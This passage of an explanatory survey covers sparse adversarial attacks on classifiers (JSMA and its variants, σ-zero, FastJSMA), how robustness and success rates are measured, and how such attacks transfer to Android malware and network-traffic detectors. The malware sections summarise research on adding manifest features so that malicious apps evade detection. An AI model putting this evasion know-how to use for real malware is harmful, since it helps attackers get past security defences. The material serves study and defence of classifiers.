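Papernot and colleagues set nine limits between 0.3% and 38.3% of the pixels and made 9,000 attempts at each, or about 100 per pair. The resulting chart looks much like the chart of average changes.

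The formula covers only the range of success rates that the attack reached, so a pair can get a low hardness value even if the attack almost never works. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed with the tightest limit and 3% with the loosest, changing 2% and 8% of the pixels. The pair's hardness is then 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, far below 1.8. The published values are probably not distorted this badly, because the loosest limit allowed 300 changed pixels and most attempts succeed well before that. But the values for the pairs with the most failures are still somewhat too low.

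### Adversarial distance and robustness

Hardness is only available after thousands of attacks. A defender would rather know in advance which inputs are vulnerable, so Papernot and colleagues looked for a quantity they could compute from a single image. They tried several complicated estimators, some of them based on second derivatives, and settled on a simple count, the adversarial distance:

A(X,t) = 1 − (number of features with a positive saliency score for t) / M

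M is the total number of features, and the scores come from JSMA's first round. The experiments counted pixel pairs instead of single pixels. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs, so if 76,734 of them have a positive score for the target class 7, the adversarial distance to 7 is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A value close to 1 means that few pairs look useful to the attacker, which should make it hard to get the image classified as the target.

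Averaged over 1,000 images, the adversarial distances varied across digit pairs in a pattern similar to the hardness values. Papernot and colleagues took this as confirmation, though they compared the two charts by eye and gave no correlation coefficient. In an online summary of the paper, David Stutz likes the measure because it comes directly from the trained network and doesn't depend on a particular loss function.

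However, A isn't a distance. If 5 were added to the network's logit for the current class on every input, the attack would need to change more pixels to reach the target class, but A would stay the same because none of the slopes would change. A is also usually positive for the class an image already belongs to, where a distance should be 0.

A high value doesn't guarantee safety either, because the count ignores the size of the slopes. If only one pixel in an image has a positive score but its slope is very steep, the single-pixel version of A is 783/784, almost the maximum, yet changing that one pixel may be enough to fool the network. A can still make useful predictions for typical MNIST images, since those with many positive-scoring pixels will often take fewer changes to fool the network. But it doesn't give an amount of change below which the network is certain to be right.

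For the network as a whole, Papernot and colleagues propose the smallest adversarial distance over a large, representative set of images and all their wrong classes:

R(F) = min A(X,t)

They call this the robustness of the network F and suggest the training set as a good approximation of all inputs. The training set has 60,000 images with nine targets each, so the result depends only on the smallest of 540,000 values. They mention that an average could replace the minimum but leave that choice to later work. They report no value of R for their own network.

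All three measures depend on JSMA. Hardness comes from running the attack, and the other two come from its saliency map. A different attack, or a version of JSMA that darkens pixels, would give different values for the same network.

### A measure defined without an attack

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) define robustness separately from the method of finding adversarial examples. They start with the distance ρ from an image to the nearest input with a different label, measured in the L-infinity norm. For a budget ε, they define adversarial frequency as the share of test images with ρ ≤ ε, and adversarial severity as the average ρ of those images.

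For example, suppose five images have distances of 5, 8, 15, 30 and 40 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. Bastani and colleagues used a budget of 20. Three of the five distances are within that budget, so the frequency is 60% and the severity is (5 + 8 + 15)/3 ≈ 9.3. A smaller severity is worse because the adversarial examples are closer. Frequency usually matters more, and severity helps to distinguish networks with similar frequencies.

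Computing ρ exactly was too hard for networks of realistic size, so Bastani and colleagues searched only the region around each image where the network behaves as a linear function. The adversarial example this finds may not be the nearest, so their estimates of ρ can be too large, but they were considerably more accurate than those from the search of Szegedy and colleagues. When Bastani and colleagues tested a network retrained on examples from the older search, it looked more robust under that search but not under their own. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) still describes accurate measurement of robustness as an open question.

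### What people saw

The 97.10% is based only on the network's answers. For the altered images to be adversarial examples, people must still see the original digit. Papernot and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed participants original and altered digits and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They report 349 participants, but the three groups they describe add up to 461, so some people may have taken part more than once.

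| Images | Correctly read |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | about 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | 71% |

In the main experiment, the attack could change at most 112 of an image's 784 pixels, or 14.29%. People misread about 10% of the images altered within that limit, compared with 4.7% of the originals. If people would misread the same share of the successful attacks, about 87% of all attempts fooled the network and left the digit readable.

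Papernot and colleagues show that the changes mostly don't affect how people read the digits, which is enough for the definition of an adversarial example. They also conclude that people can't perceive the changes, but their questions don't test this. Participants had to name the digit, and someone can easily read a 4 with white speckles all over it. The speckles are conspicuous enough for a simple calculation to detect, because the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the altered images than in the originals. An attacker who needs to go unnoticed would have to make less conspicuous changes.

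The study also varied how much the brightness of each selected pixel changed. When the change was at most 0.7 of the full range, people read the digits about as well as the originals, but their accuracy fell to about 90% when pixels changed by the full range in either direction.

Changing only a few pixels can still make people read a digit as a different one. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tried to do this with 100 MNIST test images. For each, they looked for a similar image of another digit, shifted and rotated it slightly to fit, and copied over only the parts of the difference that seemed necessary. They then asked 40 people to label the results. For 55 of the images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit, and these images differed from the originals by 25.9 pixels on average. One 3 became a 5 with 20 changed pixels. JSMA changed about 32 pixels in a typical success, which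 is more than enough to draw a different digit, but it scatters the changes wherever the network is sensitive, so they rarely complete a stroke.

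## How do success rates vary with the attack, the images and the architecture?

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Combey and colleagues reported a success rate of 84.91% for JSMA, while Gao and colleagues reported 43.79%. Combey and colleagues required the attack to reach a chosen class and let it change up to 112 features. Gao and colleagues used an untargeted version, which has an easier goal, but let it change only 8 pixels. They also attacked a different network and counted successes differently. Both figures can be correct, and we can't tell from them which network is more robust.

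### What has to match before two rates can be compared

The attack's budget has the most obvious effect on its success rate. When Gao and colleagues raised the number of pixels their attack could change from 2 to 50, its success rate on the same CIFAR-10 network rose from 26.0% to 69.5%.

Success rates are higher for untargeted attacks because they only need to reach the easiest wrong class, while a targeted rate is an average over easy and hard classes. If an attack can push every image into six of the nine wrong classes, its targeted success rate is 67% and its untargeted success rate is 100%.

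Researchers also differ in how they treat images that the network misclassifies before any attack. Combey and colleagues leave these images out. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, count them as successes with no changed features. Their attack, also called σ-zero, had a success rate of 76.53% with at most 24 changed features on a CIFAR-10 network with 89.69% accuracy. The network misclassified 10.31% of the images from the start, so the attack itself caused errors on 66.22% of all images, or 74% of those the network had classified correctly. The effect is larger on ImageNet, where networks make more mistakes. For two of the six ImageNet networks in the same study, the median number of changed features is 0, so at least half of the test images were already misclassified.

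Gao and colleagues calculate the success rate as the number of successes divided by the number of all images tested. On ImageNet, changing random pixels succeeded on only 2.97% of images. Their network, a ResNet-18, misclassifies far more than 2.97% of unaltered photographs, so they can't have counted all of those errors as successes.

A fair comparison also gives each attack the same amount of computation. When Cinà and colleagues cut σ-zero from 1,000 steps to 100, its success rate on one CIFAR-10 network fell from 73.02% to 57.71% with the same limit of 50 features. The starting point can matter even more. The Brendel and Bethge attack begins at a misclassified image and moves towards the original along the decision boundary. Even with no limit on the changes, it succeeded on only 14.70% of images on the network with 89.69% accuracy, because it often failed to find a starting point. When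 given one, it succeeded on every image.

### Saliency attacks without a fixed target

Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted JSMA removes the need to choose a target class by reversing the saliency map. When it brightens pixels, it picks pairs that lower the output for the correct class and raise the combined output of the other classes. It stops as soon as the label changes.

Maximal JSMA also removes the need to choose between brightening and darkening pixels in advance. In each round, it scores every pixel pair for every class and both directions, then makes the change with the highest score. It can brighten two pixels to raise a wrong class's score, then darken two others in the next round to lower the correct class's score. If each step changes a pixel only partway, the pixel can stay available for several rounds, so the attack records the direction of each change to avoid repeatedly brightening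 and darkening the same pixel.

Wiyatno and Xu set no limit on the number of changed pixels, and nearly all attacks on undefended networks succeeded, so the useful comparison is the average number of changes. On MNIST, the probability version of Maximal JSMA changed 14.1 pixels, compared with 17.9 for ordinary JSMA aimed at the easiest target for each image. On CIFAR-10, it needed 19.1 changes, compared with 15.5 for ordinary JSMA. Maximal JSMA considers more options in each round, but its search is still greedy, so it doesn't guarantee a smaller total.

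The choice between logits and probabilities mattered much less when JSMA had no fixed target. Non-targeted JSMA changed 20.0 MNIST pixels with logits and 18.8 with probabilities, while ordinary, targeted JSMA needed almost three times as many pixels with logits as with probabilities.

### Weighting the saliency map

Weighted JSMA, by Combey and colleagues, keeps the target class but changes the part of the map that describes the competing classes. It replaces the plain sum of their slopes with

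Bᵢ = Σₖ Fₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

where Fₖ is the current probability of class k, Zₖ is its logit, and the sum leaves out the target. The score is the target's slope times the absolute value of Bᵢ, provided that the slope is positive and Bᵢ is negative. For the pixel in the earlier example that plain JSMA accepts although it makes the target less likely, Bᵢ = 0.5 × 4 − 0 × 6 = 2. This is positive, so the weighted map rejects the pixel.

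Taylor JSMA, a second variant, also multiplies both parts of the score by 1 − xᵢ, which is how much the pixel's value can still increase. A pixel at 0.95 therefore gets 1/400 the score of a pixel at 0 with the same slopes.

Combey and colleagues tested all three attacks on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, which passes small filters over the image as LeNet does. The targeted success rate was 84.91% for the original JSMA, 94.99% for weighted JSMA and 96.96% for Taylor JSMA. Successful attempts changed an average of 46.13, 38.82 and 37.45 features, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from the probability weights. The new attacks are also faster, because the extra multiplications take almost no time and the attacks finish in fewer rounds. On MNIST, weighted JSMA ran 1.28 times as fast as the original and Taylor JSMA 1.41 times as fast.

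### Two gradients in place of the Jacobian

None of these variants solves the problem of large images, because they still compute a gradient for every class and score every pair of pixels. FastJSMA, an untargeted attack by Gao and colleagues, computes two gradients instead.

A backward pass through a network computes the gradient of a single number. The full Jacobian needs one backward pass per class, but a weighted sum of the outputs needs only one in total. Gao and colleagues obtain such sums by comparing the network's outputs with artificial target values. Let c be the current class and N the number of classes. For what they call the class excitation gradient, the artificial value is Fc − 1 for the current class and Fⱼ + 1 for every other class j. If the loss is half the squared difference between outputs and artificial values, its gradient is

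∇Fc − Σⱼ ∇Fⱼ

The class suppression gradient concentrates on one candidate class a. Its artificial values are Fc − 1 for the current class, Fa + √N for the candidate and the unchanged outputs for the rest, so the same loss gives

∇Fc − √N · ∇Fa

FastJSMA divides each gradient by its average absolute value, multiplies the suppression gradient by N and adds the two. It then discards pixels below a threshold and changes the most influential one that remains.

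Gao and colleagues describe this as mathematically equivalent to JSMA's saliency computation, but the two can rank pixels differently. JSMA multiplies two effects and rejects some pixels, while FastJSMA adds two scores. Adding is much faster because a pair's score is then the sum of its two pixels' scores, so the best pair is always the two best pixels and the attack doesn't have to search through pairs. The factor N also gives the gradients very unequal weights, so on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the excitation gradient can hardly affect the ranking.

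On CIFAR-10, where the weights are 10 to 1, the attack succeeded on 43.98% of images with both gradients, 35.75% with the suppression gradient alone and 30.66% with the excitation gradient alone. The attack can also try several candidate classes, stopping at the first success. In a separate test, its success rate rose from 35.2% with one candidate to 44.7% with ten.

Gao and colleagues compared the attacks on ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network with 18 layers. With 8 pixels changed per CIFAR-10 image, FastJSMA succeeded on 43.98% of images, non-targeted JSMA on 43.79% and weighted JSMA on 51.56%. Random pixel changes succeeded on 7.55%. FastJSMA took an average of 0.34 milliseconds per image, non-targeted JSMA 11.8 and weighted JSMA 8.6. Weighted JSMA fooled the network on 758 more of the 10,000 test images than FastJSMA but took 25 times as long.

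The difference in speed grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes, FastJSMA took 0.75 milliseconds per image and non-targeted JSMA took 61.2. On ImageNet, both older attacks ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, while FastJSMA took 7.9 milliseconds per image and succeeded on 54.89% of images with 196 changed pixels. Gao and colleagues chose this number to match the share of pixels changed on CIFAR-10, but 196 pixels are 0.39% of a 224-by-224 image, half the 0.78% that 8 pixels make up in a CIFAR image.

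### How much the older optimisation attack gains

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which changed far fewer MNIST pixels than JSMA, also needs fewer changes on colour photographs but takes much longer. Combey and colleagues ran it on 100 CIFAR-10 images that their network classified correctly. The attack succeeded in 99.89% of targeted attempts and changed 24.97 features on average. Taylor JSMA changed 37.45 on average, but that figure leaves out attempts that did not succeed within the limit of 112 features, so the true difference is probably larger. Carlini and Wagner's attack took about an hour and a half to produce nine adversarial examples from one image, while the weighted and Taylor attacks took 100 seconds.

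The gap was smaller for untargeted attacks on images of German traffic signs, with changes limited to 3.7% of the features. Combey and colleagues' combination of their probability weights with Maximal JSMA succeeded on 99.37% of 1,000 images, changed an average of 15.52 features and took an hour and 45 minutes. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed fewer features, an average of 13.56, but succeeded on 97.81% of the images and took three days. Plain untargeted JSMA succeeded on 91.35%.

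### Minimising a smooth version of the L0 norm

The L0 norm is difficult to minimise with gradients because it only counts. If a feature changes by 0.4, reducing the change to 0.3 leaves the count the same, so the slope is zero. The count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. σ-zero replaces the L0 norm of a change x with a smooth formula:

L̂₀(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ² / (xᵢ² + σ)

The researchers set σ to 0.001. Suppose the change has three entries, (0.4, 0, −0.01). The formula gives

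0.16/0.161 + 0 + 0.0001/0.0011 ≈ 0.994 + 0 + 0.091 = 1.085

The true L0 norm is 2, but the formula counts the small third entry as only about a tenth of a changed feature. The formula's slope is about 0.03 in size at the first entry and 16.5 at the third, so gradient descent pushes the small change strongly back towards zero and barely affects the large one.

σ-zero minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong-class logit, plus a penalty of 1, for as long as the network classifies the image correctly. The second is the smooth norm divided by the number of features. Once the network misclassifies the image, the first term is zero and the attack only reduces the number of changes. If it removes too many changes and the network classifies the image correctly again, the first term returns. σ-zero can therefore undo a change that turns out to be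 unnecessary, which JSMA with full steps can't do.

Gradient descent rarely brings an entry to exactly zero, so after each step the attack sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, which would delete the third entry in the example and leave one changed feature. It rises while the network is wrong and falls while the network is right. In one test on CIFAR-10, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 features, but it changed 3,070 without the threshold.

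Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other sparse attacks. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero had to change a median of 5 features, compared with 7 for the best competitors. On the most resistant CIFAR-10 network they tested, the medians were 32 for σ-zero, 34 for the Brendel and Bethge attack with a supplied starting point, and 52 for a fast general-purpose attack called FMN. The Brendel and Bethge attack took about 12 times as long as σ-zero on this network.

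σ-zero wasn't always the strongest attack. With a limit of 24 features and more computation for both, Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, reached 82.94% on one CIFAR-10 network while σ-zero reached 80.91%.

The comparison doesn't include JSMA, but the results suggest that saliency attacks miss many sparse adversarial examples. With 8 pixels, saliency attacks succeeded on about half of the images at best on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. On another ordinary network, which misclassified only 5% of the images before the attack, σ-zero needed to change no more than 5 features for half of the images. These results are only roughly comparable because the networks differ.

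| Attack | Images and network | Goal | Budget | Images wrong from the start | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | CIFAR-10, convolutional | Targeted | 112 features | Left out | 84.91% | Combey and colleagues |
| Weighted JSMA | CIFAR-10, convolutional | Targeted | 112 features | Left out | 94.99% | Same |
| Taylor JSMA | CIFAR-10, convolutional | Targeted | 112 features | Left out | 96.96% | Same |
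| Random pixels | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Untargeted | 8 pixels | Unclear | 7.55% | Gao and colleagues |
| Non-targeted JSMA | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Untargeted | 8 pixels | Unclear | 43.79% | Same |
| FastJSMA | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Untargeted | 8 pixels | Unclear | 43.98% | Same |
| Weighted JSMA | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Untargeted | 8 pixels | Unclear | 51.56% | Same |
| Random pixels | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Untargeted | 196 pixels | Not all counted as successes | 2.97% | Same |
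| FastJSMA | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Untargeted | 196 pixels | Not all counted as successes | 54.89% | Same |
| σ-zero | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Untargeted | 24 features | Counted as successes | 99.20% | Cinà and colleagues |
| σ-zero | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Untargeted | 100 features | Counted as successes | 99.7% | Same |

### Ranking attacks under equal conditions

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It records the best adversarial example found at any point in a run, since many implementations return only the last one.

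To avoid picking a single budget, the researchers look at robust accuracy over a whole range of budgets. They plot it against the budget for each attack and measure the area under the curve, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. They then build a reference by taking the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. The score, called optimality, is

(ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

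Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference fools the network on every image, A is the area for the attack, and A* is the area for the reference.

Suppose a network classifies three images correctly, and the smallest changes found by any attack alter 2, 4 and 6 features. Then the limit ε₀ is 6, and the average A* is (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4. Another attack has to alter 3, 6 and 9 features. The 9 is capped at 6, so its average A is (3 + 6 + 6)/3 = 5, and its optimality is (6 − 5)/(6 − 4) = 50%. An attack that always matches the smallest known change scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within the limit scores 0.

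Among the L0 attacks, σ-zero scored highest, at 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. FMN was second on both, with 85.3% on CIFAR-10. VFGA, an attack that adds random noise to selected features, scored 80.2% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% on ImageNet. A sparse version of projected gradient descent scored 66.7% on CIFAR-10 but 39.2% on ImageNet.

These scores depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. Its CIFAR-10 comparison has only six L0 implementations and omits both JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. A score near 100% therefore means that the other five rarely found a smaller change, but the true minimum could still be lower. Three of the researchers, including the first author, also developed σ-zero. The code is public, so others can check the ranking or add their own attacks.

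Scores in the benchmark also differed widely between implementations of the same attack. With perturbation size measured as total absolute change, one library's version of an improved projected gradient descent scored about 26% on CIFAR-10, while the original scored 90.9%. By default, the library started the search from five random points and the original started from one. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the program could try smaller budgets.

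### Which parts of an attack matter

Comparing complete attacks doesn't reveal why one does better than another, so Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, split attacks into components and recombined them. The loss (four options), the saliency map (three, including none) and the norm (three) determine which changes look useful at the current input. The other components determine how the input moves. They are whether it starts from a random point (two options), how the attack keeps features within their allowed range (two) and the optimisation method (four). This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, of which only eight were already known.

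JSMA, one of the eight, combines a saliency map with the L0 norm, plain gradient steps and no random start in this scheme. Sheatsley and colleagues had to alter its map slightly to make it work without a target class and in both directions, so their results don't apply exactly to the original attack.

The researchers compared the attacks on seven datasets with a reference similar to the one in AttackBench, and counted computing time as part of the attacker's effort. The ranking depended strongly on the type of data, the attacker's constraints and whether the network had defensive training. Even the benefit of a single component of an attack depended on the other components. The researchers concluded that testers should choose attacks to suit the application and look beyond the few standard ones. σ-zero's first place on both datasets in AttackBench doesn't contradict this, because that ranking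 covers only images, one norm and one limit on computation.

Nearly all the top attacks in AttackBench rescale the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine how far the input moves. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. These attacks differ in many other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that either feature causes the good results. An experiment on σ-zero gives more direct evidence that gradient scaling helps. Removing the scaling and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged raised the median number of changed features on one network from 32 to 65.

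### When the attacker has only a stand-in network

All the rates so far come from white-box attacks. Combey and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on the traffic-sign network. They trained a stand-in network on the original's outputs, made adversarial examples for the stand-in, and tested them on the original. With the untargeted probability version of Taylor JSMA, changing exactly 1% of the features made the stand-in misclassify 80.1% of images and the original 50.3%. At 5%, the figures were 100% and 77.2%.

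An attacker who stops as soon as the stand-in misclassifies an image will often fail on the original, because the two models' decision boundaries differ slightly. Combey and colleagues therefore kept changing features until they had used the full budget. The attack that succeeded most often on the stand-in didn't always transfer best. With a 3% budget, the weighted version of Maximal JSMA succeeded against the stand-in on 99.2% of images but only 65.3% transferred, while plain non-targeted JSMA succeeded on 94.4% and 69.3% transferred.

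### Larger images and more classes

In the σ-zero results, larger images did not need more changed features. For networks with ordinary training, the median was 5 changed features on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features and an ImageNet image of the usual size has 150,528, so the share of changed features was about 50 times smaller on ImageNet. The ImageNet median is low partly because initial errors count as successes, and networks misclassify more ImageNet photographs. But the attack still fooled the ordinary ImageNet network on 95.9% of images with at most 50 changed features, or 0.03% of the total.

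The number of classes had little effect on FastJSMA's success rate. With the same budget and type of network, it succeeded on 43.98% of CIFAR-10 images and 45.30% of CIFAR-100 images. Random changes succeeded on 15.31% of CIFAR-100 images, about twice the rate on CIFAR-10, so the attack's advantage over chance was smaller on CIFAR-100.

Images in the same collection also differ greatly in how hard they are to attack. On one ImageNet network, σ-zero succeeded on half of the images by changing at most 23 features, but failed on 14.2% even when it could change 150. A median or a success rate at a single budget doesn't show this spread.

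### Convolutional networks, transformers and adversarial training

σ-zero ran with the same settings on every network, so its results can be used to compare the networks. Some had adversarial training, in which the training program keeps generating adversarial examples and the network learns to classify them correctly. Most of these were trained against small changes to every pixel, measured in the L-infinity norm, and not against sparse attacks. WideResNet is a wider version of ResNet. XCiT is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them.

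| Images | Network | Training | Success within 24 features | Within 50 | Median features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional, first version | Adversarial | 83.79% | 99.98% | 16 |
| MNIST | Convolutional, second version | Adversarial | 98.03% | 100% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 99.20% | 100% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 79.59% | 96.93% | 11 |
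| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 73.96% | 94.21% | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Network trained against L1 changes | Adversarial | 38.60% | 73.02% | 32 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 82.6% | 95.9% | 5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 86.2% | 92.8% | 0 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S12 transformer | Adversarial | 50.7% | 65.1% | 23 |

The two WideResNets give the clearest evidence on training, because they have the same architecture and their accuracies differ by only about one percentage point. With adversarial training, 20% of the test images withstood attacks that changed 24 features, compared with less than 1% without it. At 50 features, most of this advantage was gone. The network trained against L1 attacks, which limit the total size of the changes, held up much better. The L1 norm is closer to L0 than L-infinity is, so this network's training examples probably looked more like sparse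 attacks.

On ImageNet, adversarial training gave ResNet-18 some protection but made it much less accurate. Of the images the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, at least 14% withstood 50 changed features, compared with 5% or 6% for the ordinary network. It was wrong on at least half of the images before the attack, and counting these errors makes it look weaker than the ordinary network when the attack changes at most 24 features.

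The transformer was the most resistant of the ImageNet networks. With a limit of 100 features, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% of images for the transformer and 98.1% for the adversarially trained ResNet-18. Images that the networks misclassified before the attack explain little of this gap. Among images classified correctly before the attack, σ-zero failed on about 30% for the transformer and about 4% for the ResNet.

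This doesn't establish that transformers in general resist sparse attacks better than convolutional networks. The two networks differ in size and in accuracy on unaltered images, and the transformer comes from a project that developed a training method specifically for transformers. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train several networks of each type with the same data and method, since even two LeNets trained by the same team differed by about nine percentage points in how often JSMA fooled them.

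## Do saliency attacks work on data other than images?

Saliency attacks can also fool networks that classify Android apps, network traffic and text. But success rates on such data are harder to interpret than those on images, because many of the altered inputs couldn't exist as working apps or real traffic.

An attacker can set any pixel of an image to any value and still have an image. A malware detector first converts an app into a list of features, such as whether the app can send text messages, and its network classifies only this list. Changing the list doesn't change the app, and an altered list usually can't be turned directly back into an app. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the lists the feature space and the real objects the problem space.

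The features also have constraints that pixels don't. Many are binary, so an attacker can't change them gradually. Adding a feature to an app is often easy, but removing one may break it. Some features depend on others. For example, a connection that uses one network protocol can't use a service that belongs only to another. An attack on malware must also preserve the harmful behaviour, because otherwise the detector would be correct to classify the result as harmless.

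### A detector with five features

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and reports malware if the total is above 2. The malicious app in this example sends costly text messages to everyone in the phone's contact list.

| Feature | Weight | In the app? | Can the attacker change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 4 | Yes | No, the malware needs it |
| Reads the contact list | 1 | Yes | No, the malware needs it |
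| Uses the internet | 1 | No | Yes, by adding it |
| Has a calendar screen | −2 | No | Yes, by adding it |
| Has a weather service | −1.5 | No | Yes, by adding it |

The app's score is 4 + 1 − 2 = 3. The slopes of this score are the weights, so a saliency map that allows both additions and removals ranks text messages first. Removing that feature lowers the score to −1, so the attack succeeds in feature space with one change, but the app can no longer send its messages. An attacker who keeps both necessary features can instead make two changes, adding the calendar and the weather service, which gives 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5.

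Five binary features allow 32 different lists. Eight of them contain both features the malware needs, and the detector classifies only one of these eight as harmless. Suppose the weather service can't run without the internet. Adding the weather service then also adds the internet feature, which changes the score from −0.5 to 0.5. The detector then catches every version of the malware that could run, although an attack that ignores the dependency would still appear to succeed.

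### Adding features to Android malware

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted JSMA to binary features. They trained networks on DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious Android apps. The dataset has 545,333 possible features, of which an average app has only 48.

The attack could only add features, and only those that an app declares in its manifest, a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. About 234,000 features, or 43% of the total, are of this kind. Adding one takes a single line in the manifest and doesn't change the code, so Grosse and colleagues expected the malware to keep working.

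In each round, the attack computes the slopes of the "harmless" output and adds the permitted feature with the largest slope. It stops when the network classifies the app as harmless, when no remaining feature has a positive slope, or when it has added 20 features. The slopes come from probabilities, so the attack doesn't need the full saliency formula. The limit of 20 was meant to keep the number of features normal. Malicious apps have 62 on average, and the middle half have between 35 and 83.

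Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 networks, which differed in their layers and in the share of malware in their training batches. They measured how much of the malware that a network had detected before the attack it called harmless afterwards. These are some of the results:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Malware in training batches | Misclassified after the attack | Features added on average |
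|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 50% | 84.05% | 11.48 |
| 200 | 40% | 81.89% | 11.52 |
| 200, 200 | 10% | 78.28% | 10.99 |
| 200, 200 | 40% | 64.01% | 14.84 |
| 200, 200, 200, 200 | 40% | 62.66% | 14.64 |
| 10, 10 | 40% | 55.88% | 16.12 |
| 200, 10 | 40% | 35.31% | 17.79 |

The first and last rows are the extremes among all 35 networks. Training on more malware generally made a network harder to fool, but of the two networks with layers of 10 neurons, the one trained on more malware was fooled more often, by 28 percentage points. *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gives a single rate of 63% of all malware samples.

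Only three networks misclassified less than 50% of the malware after the attack, and they wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of harmless apps, more than most of the others. Part of their resistance may come from labeling more apps as malware. This can't be the whole explanation, because another network that wrongly flagged 6.12% of harmless apps misclassified 62.34% of the malware after the attack.

The attack also succeeded more often when the attacker could add any feature the network used. When Grosse and colleagues allowed this by training networks only on manifest features, the misclassification rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%.

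### Does the altered app still work?

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four requirements for an attack on a real object. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the change must survive any clean-up before classification. The altered object must still do what the original did and look plausible to someone who inspects it. The manifest additions of Grosse and colleagues preserve the app's behaviour but may not survive clean-up, because a program that detects unused permissions could remove them.

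Changing a real app can also bring in features the attacker didn't want, as the internet connection did in the five-feature example. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. An attacker usually can't calculate them in advance, and they may raise or lower the detector's score.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can exist only if a matching attack exists in feature space. The reverse holds if the attacker can set every feature independently, as with pixels, but not in general. A successful attack in feature space therefore doesn't prove that a working app can evade the detector. Failing to find one rules out a real attack only if no adversarial feature list exists under rules that permit everything a real attacker could do. The manifest-only rule is stricter, since a malware author can also change the code. The rates that Grosse and colleagues measured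 could therefore overestimate or underestimate the real threat.

Even studies that build altered apps can overstate success. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier researchers often checked only whether an app installed and started. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can pass this test even after its harmful part has stopped working. *DroidBreaker* instead compares the activity of the original and altered apps while they run. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a malware-detection competition that tests entries with both altered feature lists and altered apps.

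### Recent sparse attacks on binary features

Most gradient attacks produce fractional values, which the attacker must then round to 0 or 1. If an attack raises ten absent features to 0.4 each, ordinary rounding sets all ten back to 0 and undoes the attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) measured this loss on the Malscan dataset of Android apps. Against an undefended network, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimises the L2 norm succeeded on at most 49.45% of malware samples with existing rounding methods and on all of them with a new one. σ-zero lost much less to rounding, succeeding on 94.88% of samples with the older methods, probably because it already concentrates its changes on a few features.

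Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then built σ-binary, a sparse attack that, like σ-zero, uses a smooth approximation of the number of changed features. It must also evade any second model used to detect tampering. Against four defences with such a model, it succeeded on more than 90% of samples with fewer than 10 changed features and on all samples with 20.

Against PAD-SMA, the most resistant defence tested, 15 earlier attacks each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the changes. σ-binary succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than 10 changed features, 89.79% with 50 and 94.56% with no limit, so the earlier attacks had clearly missed many adversarial feature lists. But this was a white-box test in feature space only, so it doesn't establish how many of those lists belong to apps that would run.

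### Network traffic

An intrusion detector looks for attacks in summaries of network connections, such as their duration, protocol and number of bytes. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, tested seven adversarial attacks, including JSMA, on malicious connections from NSL-KDD, a standard collection of traffic records. They then filtered out invalid examples. A valid record has exactly one protocol, a service and status flag that fit that protocol, and only 0 or 1 in its binary fields. Up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid, depending on the attack.

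The researchers also made examples for one neural network and tried them on seven other classifiers, before and after filtering. They report a severity score without defining it, so the change in a score after filtering is more informative than the score itself. Support vector machines, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers are older methods that don't use neural networks.

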